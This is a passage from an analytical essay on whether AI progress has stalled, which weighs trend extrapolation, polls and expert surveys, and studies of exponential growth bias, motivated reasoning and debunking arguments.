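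ln(15/14) / ln(20/14) ≈ 19%.

Today may not be a random moment either, since people tend to ask whether AI has peaked just after a disappointing release. We also know more about AI than its age. Alexander recommends this kind of reasoning only for someone in "true ignorance", and thinks a model of chips and algorithms is better if one can trust it.

The strict ceiling claim requires that progress has already ended. If a better model normally arrives about every three months, then counting from 2012, the chance that the latest one was the last is about 0.25/14.25, or just under 2%. The chance that the strict claim is true is even lower, because this figure also includes long pauses after which progress resumes.

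### How far ahead can a trend be trusted?

Most of these methods give estimates between 1% and 20% for the chance that progress ends within the next year. Only the count from 2024 gives a higher figure, and it covers a single method. It therefore seems reasonable to be about 90% confident that AI will be better in a year. The five-year estimates range from 7% to 71%, which is too wide to be much use. A forecast that far ahead has to depend on what one expects to happen to text, chips and money.

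People who expect rapid growth have the same problem. If a 40-hour horizon doubled every four months, it would reach about 20,000 hours in three years, or roughly ten years of one person's work. That would be astonishing, but the trend gives some reason to take it seriously. After ten years of such doubling, the horizon would be about 21 million working years. No one could measure that, and it is no more believable than an airliner flying at 25,000 kilometres an hour.

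## Who holds the view, and what social reasons support it?

No major poll seems to ask people directly whether AI will keep getting better. Pollsters ask whether people trust AI, how often they use it and whether they expect it to destroy jobs, so anyone who wants to know how many people believe in a ceiling has to guess from those answers.

The closest question is from YouGov (2026), which asked 1,099 American adults in the spring how likely AI was to "eventually become more intelligent than people". About 10% said it already is, 44% called it very or somewhat likely, 27% called it unlikely, and 19% weren't sure. The 27% lean towards the permanent-gap claim, that machines will never match some human ability. They needn't think AI has stopped improving, since it could get much better and still fall short of people.

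The same poll asked how AI compares with professionals at 22 tasks, now and a decade from now. On average, 19% of people said AI is better than professionals today, and 23% said it will be in ten years. That small difference suggests the public expects very little from a decade of AI research, though YouGov (2025) found a bigger difference when it asked similar questions the previous August. The table gives the share of people who rated AI somewhat or much better than professionals.

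| Task | August 2025: now | August 2025: in a decade | Spring 2026: now | Spring 2026: in a decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 42% | 57% | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 29% | 44% | 34% | 37% |
| Scientific research | 24% | 34% | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 20% | 32% | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 16% | 23% | 14% | 22% |
| Conducting therapy | 11% | 16% | 10% | 14% |
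| Average of the ten tasks in both polls | 20.8% | 30.5% | 22.7% | 26.4% |

The expected gain shrank from about 10 points to about 4 in under eight months. Some of that may come from the order of the questions, because people rated the future first in 2025 and the present first in 2026. Someone who has just rated today's AI may repeat the same answer for future AI. The comparison also misses a lot of improvement, because someone who expects AI drivers to go from dreadful to almost as good as a taxi driver would still rate them as worse than human drivers.

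Other polls suggest that most Americans think AI is moving fast. *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026), a survey of 5,119 adults, reports that 63% think it is advancing too quickly and only 2% too slowly. In a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. Neither question is about the future, but the answers suggest that the public doesn't think AI has peaked.

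### What researchers and forecasters expect

Sceptics can point to a survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society. TechSpot reports that 76% of the 475 people surveyed thought that adding computing power and data to current models was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to lead to AGI. The survey accompanied a report on the future of AI research (AAAI, March 2025), which was put together by 24 experienced researchers, according to The Decoder.

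That strongly supports the method-limit claim, but nothing broader. The question was whether scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. Someone could answer "very unlikely" while expecting AI to improve every year and stop just short of human generality, or while expecting a better method next year.

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked participants to assign probabilities to slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. The study, a joint project with the Forecasting Research Institute, ran from October 2025 to February 2026. In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a capable doctoral student does, handles half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and unloads dishwashers in some homes. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost any five-day programming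 job, and robotaxis can drive wherever people can. In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. An ability counts only if AI is as cheap and reliable as a person.

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 69 economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% |
| 38 superforecasters (people with a record of very accurate predictions) | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% |
| 401 members of the public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% |

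In none of the three scenarios does AI progress stop. A participant who thought it had already stopped would have had to put that probability under "slow", so the first column shows the highest probability each group could have given to a stop. The true figure is probably far lower, because even the slow scenario includes household robots that hardly anyone had in 2025.

The public's answers in Karger and colleagues' study are also close to the economists', though the public sample was small and consisted of people willing to complete a long online survey for money. In its chapter on public opinion, Stanford HAI (2026) writes that experts and the public see AI's trajectory very differently, but the wide gaps it names are about jobs, the economy and healthcare. People may disagree more about how AI will affect them than about how capable it will become.

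The largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, is older. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues asked 2,778 people who had published at leading conferences or in a leading journal when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Assuming science continues without major disruption, the combined forecast gave this a 50% chance by 2047. The date depends heavily on the wording. A question about every occupation instead of every task moved the 50% date to 2116, although the two questions describe nearly the same thing.

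The dates are therefore a poor guide to when this will happen, but both forecasts count against a permanent gap, and even more strongly against a strict ceiling. About 60% of researchers also said that progress in their own area had been faster in the second half of their time there, while 17% said it had been faster in the first half.

Yoshua Bengio told *The Guardian* that hitting a wall is possible but a minority scenario. In the interview that Landymore quotes, he describes a wall as an unforeseen difficulty for which "we don't find any solution quickly". He is describing a slowdown, since someone might still find the solution later.

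### Distrust of AI companies

Surveys therefore show little support for the strict claim, and the experts who come closest to it defend a weaker one. People who say that AI has peaked often have social reasons as well as technical ones. The most reasonable of the social ones is that the loudest predictions of progress come from companies that profit when others believe them.

Distrust of these companies is widespread. In a February YouGov poll (2026), 58% of Americans said they trusted AI little or not at all, and a majority thought companies were investing too much in it. CBS News found little confidence that AI companies would make sure people use the technology appropriately. According to Gallup (2026), attitudes cooled in 2026 after two years of improvement, especially among young adults, who became more sceptical about how businesses use AI. None of these results shows that distrust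 makes people doubt further progress, and a person can distrust a company because they think its product is becoming too powerful.

AI companies have given people reasons to be wary. Elon Musk predicted in late 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. Few people would say that happened. David Cahn of the investment firm Sequoia Capital wrote that "nothing short of AGI" would justify the investments proposed for the coming decade, so companies seeking that money also have a strong motive to say that AGI is near.

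It makes sense to discount what such a company says, but there is a limit to how far this should go. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a company has made a real advance. The company would announce one 95% of the time if it had, and 80% of the time if it hadn't. After an announcement, the chance of a real advance is

0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) ≈ 54%.

The announcement is almost worthless as evidence, so someone who gave the next model a 50% chance of being better should hardly change that estimate. It should fall below 50% only if the company makes such announcements more often when its next model isn't better. Distrust of a company is a good reason to ignore its claims about its next model, but not a reason to believe the model won't be better.

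Some people go further and treat any claim that AI is capable as advertising, including warnings that it is dangerous. Commentators have noticed this in online arguments, but no survey seems to have measured it. The suspicion has some basis, because warning that a product may be too powerful makes it sound impressive. But it explains other cases badly. Gizmodo reports that more than 100,000 people, including Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until certain conditions are met, which is hard to explain as advertising. OpenAI also gave up a product it could have sold when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns.

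Not everyone who sells AI makes bold predictions. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, has called the pursuit of superintelligence "absurd", and Marc Benioff of Salesforce has compared the excitement about AGI to hypnosis.

A person who dismisses every favourable report as marketing has almost no way to find out that AI has improved. Tests that AI companies don't run, such as METR's and Epoch AI's, are a better guide. Even these aren't fully independent, since METR needs a company's permission to examine its unreleased models.

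### From dislike to disbelief

Many people dislike what AI is doing to jobs, art or the internet, and it is easier to dislike something if you think it is also useless. Some people who worry about AI's dangers predict that this dislike will grow into a general disbelief in its abilities. They also suggest that the disbelief could sustain itself. If customers hate talking to machines, businesses will use AI less, or use only cheap versions, and customers will rarely encounter the more capable systems that might change their minds.

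The people who make this prediction admit their evidence is weak. Their main example is that Reddit users have dismissed real footage of Chinese humanoid robots as AI-generated. But some robot footage is computer-generated, so someone who has seen a few fakes is right to be suspicious.

YouGov's spring poll allows a rough test of whether dislike of AI leads people to doubt how capable it can become. If it does, groups that dislike AI more should also be more doubtful. In the poll, 51% of Democrats expected AI to have negative effects on society, compared with 41% of Republicans. Yet only 23% of Democrats thought AI was unlikely ever to become more intelligent than people, compared with 32% of Republicans. Women were more negative than men, 50% to 40%, but slightly less likely to doubt that AI would surpass people, 25% to 29%.

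The gap between the parties on future intelligence barely exceeds the margin of error, and the gap between men and women is well within it. Comparing groups also can't rule out that dislike leads to disbelief in some individuals. But the results go in the opposite direction from the prediction and fit the simpler explanation that many people dislike AI because they expect it to be powerful. In the same poll, 61% said AI would affect society a lot.

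Gallup's results fit the prediction better. As attitudes cooled in 2026, the share of people who said AI outperforms humans rose on only one task, helping students with homework, and only from 26% to 29%. Models improved a great deal over the same period. Dislike could explain why ratings barely rose, but so could the fact that many people never tried the newer models.

### Other people's jobs

Richard Susskind, who has written about technology and the legal profession for decades, describes professionals who expect AI to transform other people's work but not their own. They have an interest in thinking so, since their income and status depend on their expertise being hard to replace.

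The polls support this observation only indirectly. In YouGov's spring poll, 64% of adults expected AI to reduce the total number of jobs in the United States, but only 41% of employed people expected it to reduce jobs in their own industry. About 31% of employed people expected no effect on their industry, while 11% of adults expected no effect on jobs overall.

Those answers can all be correct. If AI cuts jobs in only four of ten equally large industries, national employment falls, and six workers in ten are right to say their own industry is safe. The questions are also about jobs, and an industry may keep its workers because of regulation or rising demand even if AI could do much of the work.

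People who know a job well may also have better reasons to doubt that a machine can do it. One expert on a Forecasting Research Institute panel, quoted by Gizmodo, said that "every job looks easy for those not actually doing it". A nurse, for example, knows about the parts of nursing that never appear in a job description. A lawyer may overestimate how easily AI could replace nurses and still be right to doubt that it could replace lawyers.

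AI researchers know both their own job and the technology that might automate it. Grace and colleagues asked them when four occupations, including AI research, would become fully automatable. They expected their own job to last well beyond truck driving and retail sales, which looks like Susskind's pattern. But AI research was the only one of the four whose predicted date had moved closer since 2016, so if the researchers were protecting their self-image, they were doing it less than before.

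People also don't seem to see themselves as exceptions when asked about intelligence in general. In a July YouGov poll that asked Americans to compare AI's ability to think with their own, more said AI was better than said it was worse.

This kind of self-interest supports, at most, the belief that AI will always fall short in one profession. An accountant who believes that AI will soon replace doctors, drivers and teachers still expects it to improve enormously.

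### Group loyalty

Opinions about AI can also signal which group a person belongs to. Commentators describe progressives who see talk of powerful AI as a distraction from corporate power, and technology enthusiasts who can't imagine AI as more than a helpful tool. In both groups, someone who says that AI may soon surpass humans can sound like an outsider. Inside AI companies and among people who worry about AI risk, doubting rapid progress can instead make someone seem badly informed.

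Some evidence suggests that party loyalty affects what people tell pollsters. In YouGov's July poll, people were more likely to say AI thinks better than the average person than to say it thinks worse, by 4 points. The gap was 13 points when the comparison was with Democrats and 15 when it was with Republicans. Most Americans belong to or lean towards one of the two parties, so these answers are hard to accept as careful estimates of what AI can do. Some people were apparently using the question to insult their opponents. About 52% said AI thinks better than Donald Trump, and 51% said the same of Joe Biden.

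The polls don't show either party to be consistently more doubtful about AI, though. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use AI and to expect good effects from it, and in July they rated its thinking higher in most comparisons. But in the spring, they were more likely than Democrats to doubt that it would ever surpass people.

Academic loyalties are harder to measure. Van der Weij notes that 67% of the AAAI survey's respondents worked in academia and 19% in companies. Universities can't afford the largest training runs, so academics stand to gain if scaling turns out to be the wrong approach, while company researchers stand to gain if it turns out to be right. Comparing the two groups' answers would help show whether these interests affect their views. Without that comparison, there is no more reason to suspect the academics of bias than the companies.

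Karger and colleagues provide some evidence that people in the same field don't all think alike. They combined 27 people from AI companies and 25 policy researchers into one group of AI experts. The middle half of that group's probabilities for the slow scenario ranged from 16.5% to 60%. That range is much wider than we should expect if working on AI obliged people to believe in rapid progress.

### News coverage

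Many people know AI mainly from the news. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on the risks of AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults that autumn and found that 44% had used AI tools minimally or not at all. In YouGov's July poll, people who rarely or never used AI rated its reasoning lower than frequent users did. Using AI may raise people's opinion of it, but people who already think well of it are probably more likely to use it.

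News coverage tends to follow product launches, which are a poor measure of progress. According to Landymore, opinion about the future of AI reversed in about three months in 2025, mostly because of two products, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. Reporters also judge a new model against what its maker promised, so a real improvement can look like a stall if the company promised too much.

Headlines simplify further. In the headline of Landymore's article, AI could be "speeding toward a sudden wall", but further down Bengio says a stall is unlikely. Gizmodo's headline on the AAAI report, *AI Experts Say We’re on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI*, is a fair account of a method-limit claim, but a hurried reader could easily take it to mean that AI is stuck. Gizmodo's other headline is that the average expert disagrees with Big Tech, but the experts it refers to gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance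 by 2030 and expected AI to be the "technology of the century".

These are a few examples, and only a systematic count of headlines would show how common the pattern is. Coverage of launches can also exaggerate in the other direction. In September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra had brought in an "AGI era" relied partly on a puzzle score that depended on a specialised harness.

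## What psychological reasons lead people to doubt further progress?

People are bad at judging exponential growth, so they could underestimate AI even if they had nothing at stake and read no misleading headlines. *Unaware or Unaccepting* (Meikle, 2018) gives the example of a disease that starts with one person and doubles its cases every day. Fewer than 1% of the world's 7.5 billion people have it on day 27, but everyone has it by day 34. The number of cases on day n is 2^(n − 1), so it grows by a factor of 128 in those seven days.

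Psychologists call this error exponential growth bias. *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases* quotes Stango and Zinman's definition, "the pervasive tendency to linearize exponential functions when assessing them intuitively". In other words, people tend to add about the same amount at each step when they should multiply.

The classic illustration is a chessboard with one grain on the first square, two on the second, four on the third and so on. Teichman and Zamir (2022) give the total as 18,446,744,073,709,551,615 grains. In the University of Kansas' *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*, Meikle, by then a business professor there, says that doubling a penny 64 times gives more than $184 billion. The correct figure is about $184 quadrillion, a million times as much. The error, whether his or the press office's, is consistent with his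 point that people underestimate exponential growth.

### Experiments on exponential growth

Wagenaar and Sagaria started the research on this bias in 1975, with a study in which people forecast pollution. They concluded that people badly underestimate exponential growth whether they see it in a table or on a graph. Researchers still cite the study often, but Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, called it "seriously flawed". The faults were in the design of the experiment, so the participants may have reasoned better than Wagenaar and Sagaria thought. But Hamann also remarks that even experienced researchers readily underestimate exponential growth.

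Later experiments with other designs also found the bias. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, people in March 2020 guessed the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses formed an almost straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. They underestimated the growth over the five days by 45.7%.

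The way growth is described greatly affects how much people underestimate it. *Intuition and exponential growth* describes an experiment in which people estimated the size of a fast-growing epidemic, and the right answer was about a million cases. When the researchers described the growth as 26% a day, 90% of people guessed too low, and the median guess was 15,000. When they described the same growth as a doubling every three days, 67% guessed too low, and the median was 256,000. In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people underestimated growth most on charts with ordinary axes and less on charts with logarithmic ones, where equal distances stand for equal multiples. METR reports its time horizons with a doubling time, which ought to make people less likely to underestimate the growth.

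Meikle tested how the bias depends on the growth rate. He asked 455 people to imagine a bank deposit of $1 and guess, without calculating, what it would be worth after 20 and 40 years. Each person saw one of six growth rates. The table shows the four lowest.

| Growth per year | Correct amount after 20 years | Share who guessed too low | Correct amount after 40 years | Share who guessed too low |
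|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $6.73 | 61% | $45 | 79% |
| 25% | $87 | 79% | $7,523 | 88% |
| 50% | $3,325 | 98% | $11 million | 100% |
| 100% | $1.05 million | 92% | $1.1 trillion | 95% |

At 50% growth, the median guess for year 40 was about $135. The bias is hardly noticeable for slow growth over a short period and enormous for fast growth over a long one. But Meikle points out that people forecasting technology can use a calculator.

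Exponential growth bias might explain why people expect too little progress from AI, but not why they expect none. Suppose AI's time horizon, the length of task it can do, grows from 5 hours to 40 in a year, which is three doublings. Someone who expects another 35-hour increase the next year would forecast 75 hours, while the trend gives 320. That forecast is much too low, but it is still nearly double the previous year's 40.

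The bias also does no harm to forecasts of the Epoch Capabilities Index, where recent progress has been close to a straight line.

### Tasks that computers had already done

People can also be wrong about what AI does today. In September 2017, Meikle asked 213 Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs, when computers would be able to do twelve tasks. By his account, computers had already done four of them.

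| Task | Year a computer did it | Median guess | Share who said "never" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat a human in an image-matching contest | 2015 | 2020 | 10% |
| Identify types of cancer in patients | 2016 | 2030 | 15% |
| Beat a professional at poker | 2017 | 2020 | 7% |
| Scan legal documents for errors | 2017 | 2020 | 5% |

So for all four, most people gave a future date or said it would never happen. The cancer result is less reliable than the rest because the evidence the dissertation cites is a television interview about IBM's Watson system, which had mostly picked the same treatments as doctors. Picking treatments is a different task from identifying the cancer.

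He attributes the wrong answers to exponential growth bias, but people may have missed the news, since a computer had beaten four poker professionals only that year. Most of them also weren't pessimistic about the future. Someone who said in 2017 that computers would win at poker in 2020 expected them to improve within three years. The people who said "never" made an error closer to the permanent-gap claim. They were a small minority on these four tasks, but 30% said that computers would never write music that listeners couldn't tell from human music, and 15% said that they would never produce programs comparable to human ones.

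Meikle asked 388 people questions from two earlier surveys of AI experts and found that the public expected human-level AI sooner than the experts did. Meikle had predicted the opposite, because if exponential growth bias shaped people's forecasts of AI, the public should expect it later.

| Milestone | Public: 50% chance by | Experts: 50% chance by | Public: 90% chance by | Experts: 90% chance by |
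|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person | 2040 | 2045 | 2055 | 2075 |
| A computer that passes a one-hour Turing test | 2030 | 2040 | 2050 | 2075 |

The comparison is rough, because the experts had answered between 2009 and 2013 and might have given earlier dates in 2017. He also had no data on individual experts, so he couldn't check whether the differences were statistically significant. But the result doesn't support the idea that ordinary people are unusually slow to expect powerful AI.

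In a small pilot study, the public expected slower progress than an expert did. Meikle asked Stuart Russell, co-author of the most widely used AI textbook, when self-driving cars would cover 90% of the miles driven in the United States. Russell called himself more pessimistic than most experts and said probably not until 2025 or 2030. The median answer from 100 members of the public was 2055. People still do nearly all the driving in late 2026, so the public may turn out to be closer, and expecting slower progress than another group isn't necessarily a sign of bias.

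### Wanting machines to stay behind

In his 1950 paper, Turing described an argument he called "heads in the sand": thinking machines would be too dreadful, so we should hope and believe that they can't exist. He wrote that people seldom say this so openly, but suspected that it influences most who consider the question. He expected it to be strongest in intellectuals, because they value thinking more than others do and are more likely to base their belief in human superiority on it. He didn't think the argument was worth refuting and suggested that consolation would be more appropriate.

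Turing offered no evidence for this diagnosis, but psychologists have since studied the general tendency to judge evidence in favor of the conclusion one wants, which they call motivated reasoning. In the University of Kansas article, Meikle gives the example of a person with a 40% lifetime risk of cancer who estimates it at only 20%, because they don't want cancer and have been healthy so far. According to the article, this happens most often when the facts are ambiguous. Evidence about AI is often ambiguous, since a benchmark may contain faulty problems and a score may depend on the harness.

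Meikle ran three experiments on motivated reasoning about AI. The first, with 802 people, is the cleverest. Half of them compared the intelligence of computers with that of humans, and the other half compared it with that of chimpanzees. They then chose a rate at which computers become more intelligent each year, and the survey worked out what their own two answers implied for 50 years ahead. For someone who said that humans are 1,000 times more intelligent than computers and that computers improve by 50% a year, the calculation is

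1.5⁵⁰ / 1,000 ≈ 640,000.

Participants rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with a rounded version of this figure, that computers would be about 600,000 times more intelligent than humans. Average agreement was 4.29 in the human group and 4.54 in the chimpanzee group. Among the 318 people who had chosen a growth rate of at least 50%, the averages were 4.31 and 4.89, respectively.

His explanation is that people don't mind if computers surpass chimpanzees but do mind if computers surpass humans. But someone who doesn't mind could also think overtaking humans less likely, because humans are more intelligent than chimpanzees and overtaking them is a bigger achievement. The averages are also above 4, the middle of the scale, so even the human group leaned slightly towards accepting what its answers implied. The lowest growth rate on offer was 1% a year, so nobody could answer that computers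 had stopped improving.

In the second experiment, 639 people rated how much they agreed with four predictions, each in a neutral, positive or negative version. One neutral version said that by 2060 computers and robots would be able to do most tasks that humans can do today. The positive version added that this would free people to pursue their passions, and the negative version added that it would cause mass unemployment. Average agreement was 4.16 for the neutral versions, 4.15 for the positive and 3.66 for the negative.

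A longer prediction can't be more likely than the shorter one it contains, so some drop in agreement is reasonable. But agreement didn't drop for the positive versions, which were also longer, and this is decent evidence for motivated reasoning. The evidence is weaker because some of the bad consequences were less likely than the good ones. If every car drives itself, passengers can sleep on the way, but it doesn't follow that the law will forbid people to drive, as the negative version claimed. Someone who rejected that version may have doubted only the ban.

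The third experiment, with 909 people, tested both biases together. Participants read that computers would either help people or replace them in a growing number of jobs, and that this number would grow slowly, moderately or fast. They agreed more with the pleasant future (4.09) than with the unpleasant one (3.48), and more when growth was slow (3.99) than when it was fast (3.63). Meikle also predicted that exponential growth bias would be worse for unpleasant futures, but didn't find this.

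Here too, the two futures differed in more than how pleasant they were, because a computer has to be much more capable to replace people in essentially all jobs than to help them. The fast version also contains an arithmetic error. It gave 2055 as the year computers would reach all 125 million American jobs, but a number that starts at 50,000 in 2018 and grows 50% a year passes 125 million in 2038. Participants therefore doubted a date 17 years later than the stated growth implied, which makes their resistance to fast growth look a little stronger.

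Meikle and Bonner followed this up in 2024 with two experiments on several hundred Americans, reported in *Unaware and Unaccepting*. According to the University of Kansas, people rejected the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the growth rate themselves. In one sample question, participants were asked to imagine that AI equals human intelligence in 20 years and say how positive they felt about that future. Answers to this question help establish that people have a motive to doubt further progress, but they aren't forecasts of what AI will do.

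Together, these experiments make it likely that people agree somewhat less with predictions they dislike. The effects are small, between a quarter and six tenths of a point on a seven-point scale. Other factors also influence whether people agree with a prediction, and in YouGov's spring poll, groups with a more negative view of AI were, if anything, less likely to doubt that it would surpass people.

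### Which traits people call human

A more specific motive is the wish to be special. When the program AlphaGo was beating the world's best Go players, the Stanford psychologists Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin noticed that people seemed defensive and soon turned to what AI couldn't yet do. *In an Age of Ubiquitous AI* (Simmons, 2023) reports that, to study this, they listed ten human traits that AI shares, such as using logic and recognising faces, and ten they considered distinctively human, such as having a sense of humour and feeling love.

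They first asked 200 people to rate how capable humans and AI are on each of the 20 traits. Participants rated humans higher on all of them, including doing computations and remembering things. Participants may have had something broader in mind than arithmetic and storage, but a pocket calculator is better at arithmetic than a person.

In the main test, about 800 people read an article about either the AI revolution or trees, then rated how essential each trait is to being human. Those who had read about AI rated the distinctive traits higher, which Santoro and Monin call the AI effect. In their summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, they report four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants, in addition to the survey. Reading about AI did not lead people to rate the shared traits, such as logic, as less essential, although Santoro and Monin had expected it to.

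Most of the traits that gained importance, such as being spiritual or having desires, aren't capabilities, so someone can value them more and still expect AI to improve at every task. The experiments also took place before ChatGPT made language models familiar, and Santoro and Monin wonder whether people who use such tools every day still feel threatened.

Art is closer to a test of capability, because people judge a piece of work. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four experiments in which 1,708 participants saw artworks labelled as made by either a human or an AI. People liked the same work less with the AI label, because it seemed less creative and inspired less awe. The effect was stronger in those who believed that only humans can be creative.

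This isn't necessarily a mistake. Many people would pay less for a perfect copy of a painting than for the original, because they care how a work came about. But if the label also lowers people's opinion of the skill involved, they may miss real improvement whenever they know a machine did the work. This last step is conjecture, because Millet and colleagues measured how people value art, Santoro and Monin measured what people consider human, and neither team asked whether AI would keep improving.

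### Moving the standard

Many AI researchers complain that people stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. This habit of moving the standard is also called the "AI effect", which is confusing because Santoro and Monin's participants didn't do it. They kept logic on the list and gave more weight to other things. But Monin has noticed the habit outside the laboratory. He told Simmons that people responded to each advance by saying it was "not real intelligence", just mimicry and pattern matching.

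People once considered many abilities safe from machines. A 2013 textbook on decision making, quoted by Meikle, opens by saying that recognising faces and catching a ball are far beyond the most powerful computers. A decade later, Santoro and Monin listed recognising faces among the traits that people share with AI, and their survey participants broadly agreed. Hardly anyone now mentions face recognition as a sign of a machine's intelligence.

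Moving the standard can make steady progress look like no progress. Suppose someone keeps a list of ten things AI can't do, and replaces each one with something harder when AI learns to do it. After ten years the list may have changed completely, but it still has ten items, and AI seems as far from real intelligence as ever. This would be a better explanation than exponential growth bias for the belief that AI isn't getting anywhere. But we have only anecdotes about how often people think this way. Monin's remark is an observation, and the one prediction he and Santoro tested in this area failed: people did not downgrade the shared traits.

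A new standard can also be reasonable. If a machine does well on a test without the ability the test was meant to detect, the test needs replacing. François Chollet changed his ARC-AGI puzzles twice after models improved at them, but he kept his 2019 definition of intelligence. A fair critic writes down in advance what would count as success. Carlini's old prediction about coherent paragraphs was specific enough for later models to prove it wrong.

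### Judging AI from limited use

Most people don't read benchmark reports, so they judge AI by what happens when they use it. Davies and Roy-Stang (2025) review biases that could distort these judgements. People tend to rely on whatever comes to mind easily, especially if it stirred up strong feelings (the availability heuristic), and to judge a whole field by one example. Davies and Roy-Stang also expect a person's first and latest encounters with AI to count for more than those in between.

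These are predictions from general psychology, not findings about AI. Davies and Roy-Stang suggest testing the last one by asking people to recall their encounters with AI and rate how positive each was, then checking which ratings best predict their current opinion of AI. The biases could also either increase or reduce doubt, because a person may remember a striking success as easily as a striking failure.

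A common explanation is that sceptics have tried only free or old versions of AI. This is plausible for people who tried a chatbot once in 2023, disliked it and never went back, because they haven't seen the models improve since. But using old versions doesn't by itself create the impression of a plateau. Someone who always uses free models a year behind the best ones still sees AI improve at about the normal rate, only a year late. YouGov's finding that frequent users rate AI's reasoning more highly fits the common explanation but doesn't prove it.

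Memorable failures could hide progress even from regular users. Imagine someone who asks a chatbot 20 factual questions a week while its error rate falls from 10% to 2%. With the better model, the chance of at least one wrong answer in a given week is

1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%,

and over ten weeks it is 98%. The chatbot has become five times as reliable, but the user still catches it in a mistake every few weeks. If the mistakes are what they remember, they will conclude that nothing has changed. Social media makes this worse. If people ask chatbots a hundred million questions a day and only one answer in a million is spectacularly stupid, there are still a hundred of them to share every day. This too is conjecture as an account of why people doubt AI, although the arithmetic is sound.

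Finally, some gains are hard to see without the right skills. Users notice that a new model is better only if it succeeds where the old one failed and they can tell that it did. The older model was already good enough for easy requests, such as Raffel's taco recipe, and most people can't judge the answers to very hard ones. Hardly anyone could have noticed the rise in FrontierMath scores by reading the solutions.

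The same lack of skill can make the older model look better than it was, because people who can't follow a proof can't tell a confident wrong one from a correct one. Some results are easy to check without expertise, though, such as whether an app works. If this explanation is right, non-specialists should notice progress in software much more readily than progress in mathematics or law. An experimenter could test this by showing them unlabelled work from an old and a new model and comparing their ratings with those of specialists.

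## Does explaining why people hold the view show that it is wrong?

Someone who doubts AI progress because the idea frightens them may still be right. The genetic fallacy is the mistake of treating a belief's origin as proof that it is true or false. *Why the Genetic Fallacy is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021), by the philosopher Maarten Boudry, gives an example. Nazi Germany was the first country to ban smoking in public. The tobacco industry brought this up when other countries considered bans, even though smoking causes cancer no matter who noticed it first.

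Boudry still thinks the origin of a belief often matters. If a friend says the CIA is tapping his phone, and you then learn that he suffers from persecutory delusions, you stop taking the suspicion seriously, even though the CIA could be listening. In Boudry's view, a belief's origin is irrelevant only when very strong independent evidence supports the belief, as with the belief that smoking is harmful.

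### What a debunking argument can show

Philosophers call the careful version of this reasoning a debunking argument. Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, sets it out roughly like this:

1. A certain process explains why a person believes something.
2. That process doesn't track the truth, so it could have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So the person's belief is unjustified.

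The simplest case is a person who decides what to believe by flipping a coin. Kahane stresses that the conclusion is only about whether the belief is justified, and the belief itself may be true. Klement (2002) remarks in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?* that even a magic eight-ball gives the right answer half the time. To show from its origin that a belief is probably false, one would need to show that it came from a process that is wrong more often than right, such as a teenager believing the opposite of whatever their parents believe. Nobody has shown that doubts about AI come from a process like that.

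Bourget and Mendelovici (2023), in *Debunking Debunking*, express the idea with probabilities. A reason J for believing P loses its force when one learns that J is no likelier if P is true than if it is false:

p(J | P) ≤ p(J | not P).

In their example, Carlos thinks Bob is a good student because Bob got an A, and then learns that the teacher gives everyone an A. The grade is therefore no evidence that Bob is a good student, but he may still be one.

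The formula also gives the value of a biased person's opinion. Suppose someone puts the chance that AI will stop improving within a year at 10%, and a colleague tells them that it will. If the colleague had a 60% chance of saying so if it were true and a 20% chance if it were false, the estimate should rise to

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25%.

If the colleague dislikes AI so much that the chance is 60% either way, the estimate stays at 10%. It doesn't fall, because an opinion that carries no information isn't evidence for the opposite view. A thousand colleagues with the same bias wouldn't change the estimate either.

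A debunking argument therefore stops a person's belief from counting as evidence, but it doesn't weaken their arguments. Bourget and Mendelovici imagine a girl, Gabby, who has never seen a ripe Gala apple when a random cosmic event gives her an unshakeable belief that they are red. Later she sees plenty of red ones. Her belief is then justified, even though the apples played no part in causing it. Similarly, a person may start to doubt AI out of dislike and later find a good argument for that doubt. LeCun's argument about accumulating errors depends on whether models make uncorrected errors at a constant rate, which researchers can measure without knowing his motives.

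Debunking works best against people who feel that AI has peaked but have no argument for it. Even then, the first premise is hard to establish, because the off-track cause has to explain the belief so fully that evidence played no part in it. Kahane points out that Einstein might never have studied physics if he had been a better musician, and that this is no reason to doubt relativity. The experiments on motivated reasoning about AI found effects far too small to explain the belief fully. Many people who doubt AI have also seen it make real mistakes.

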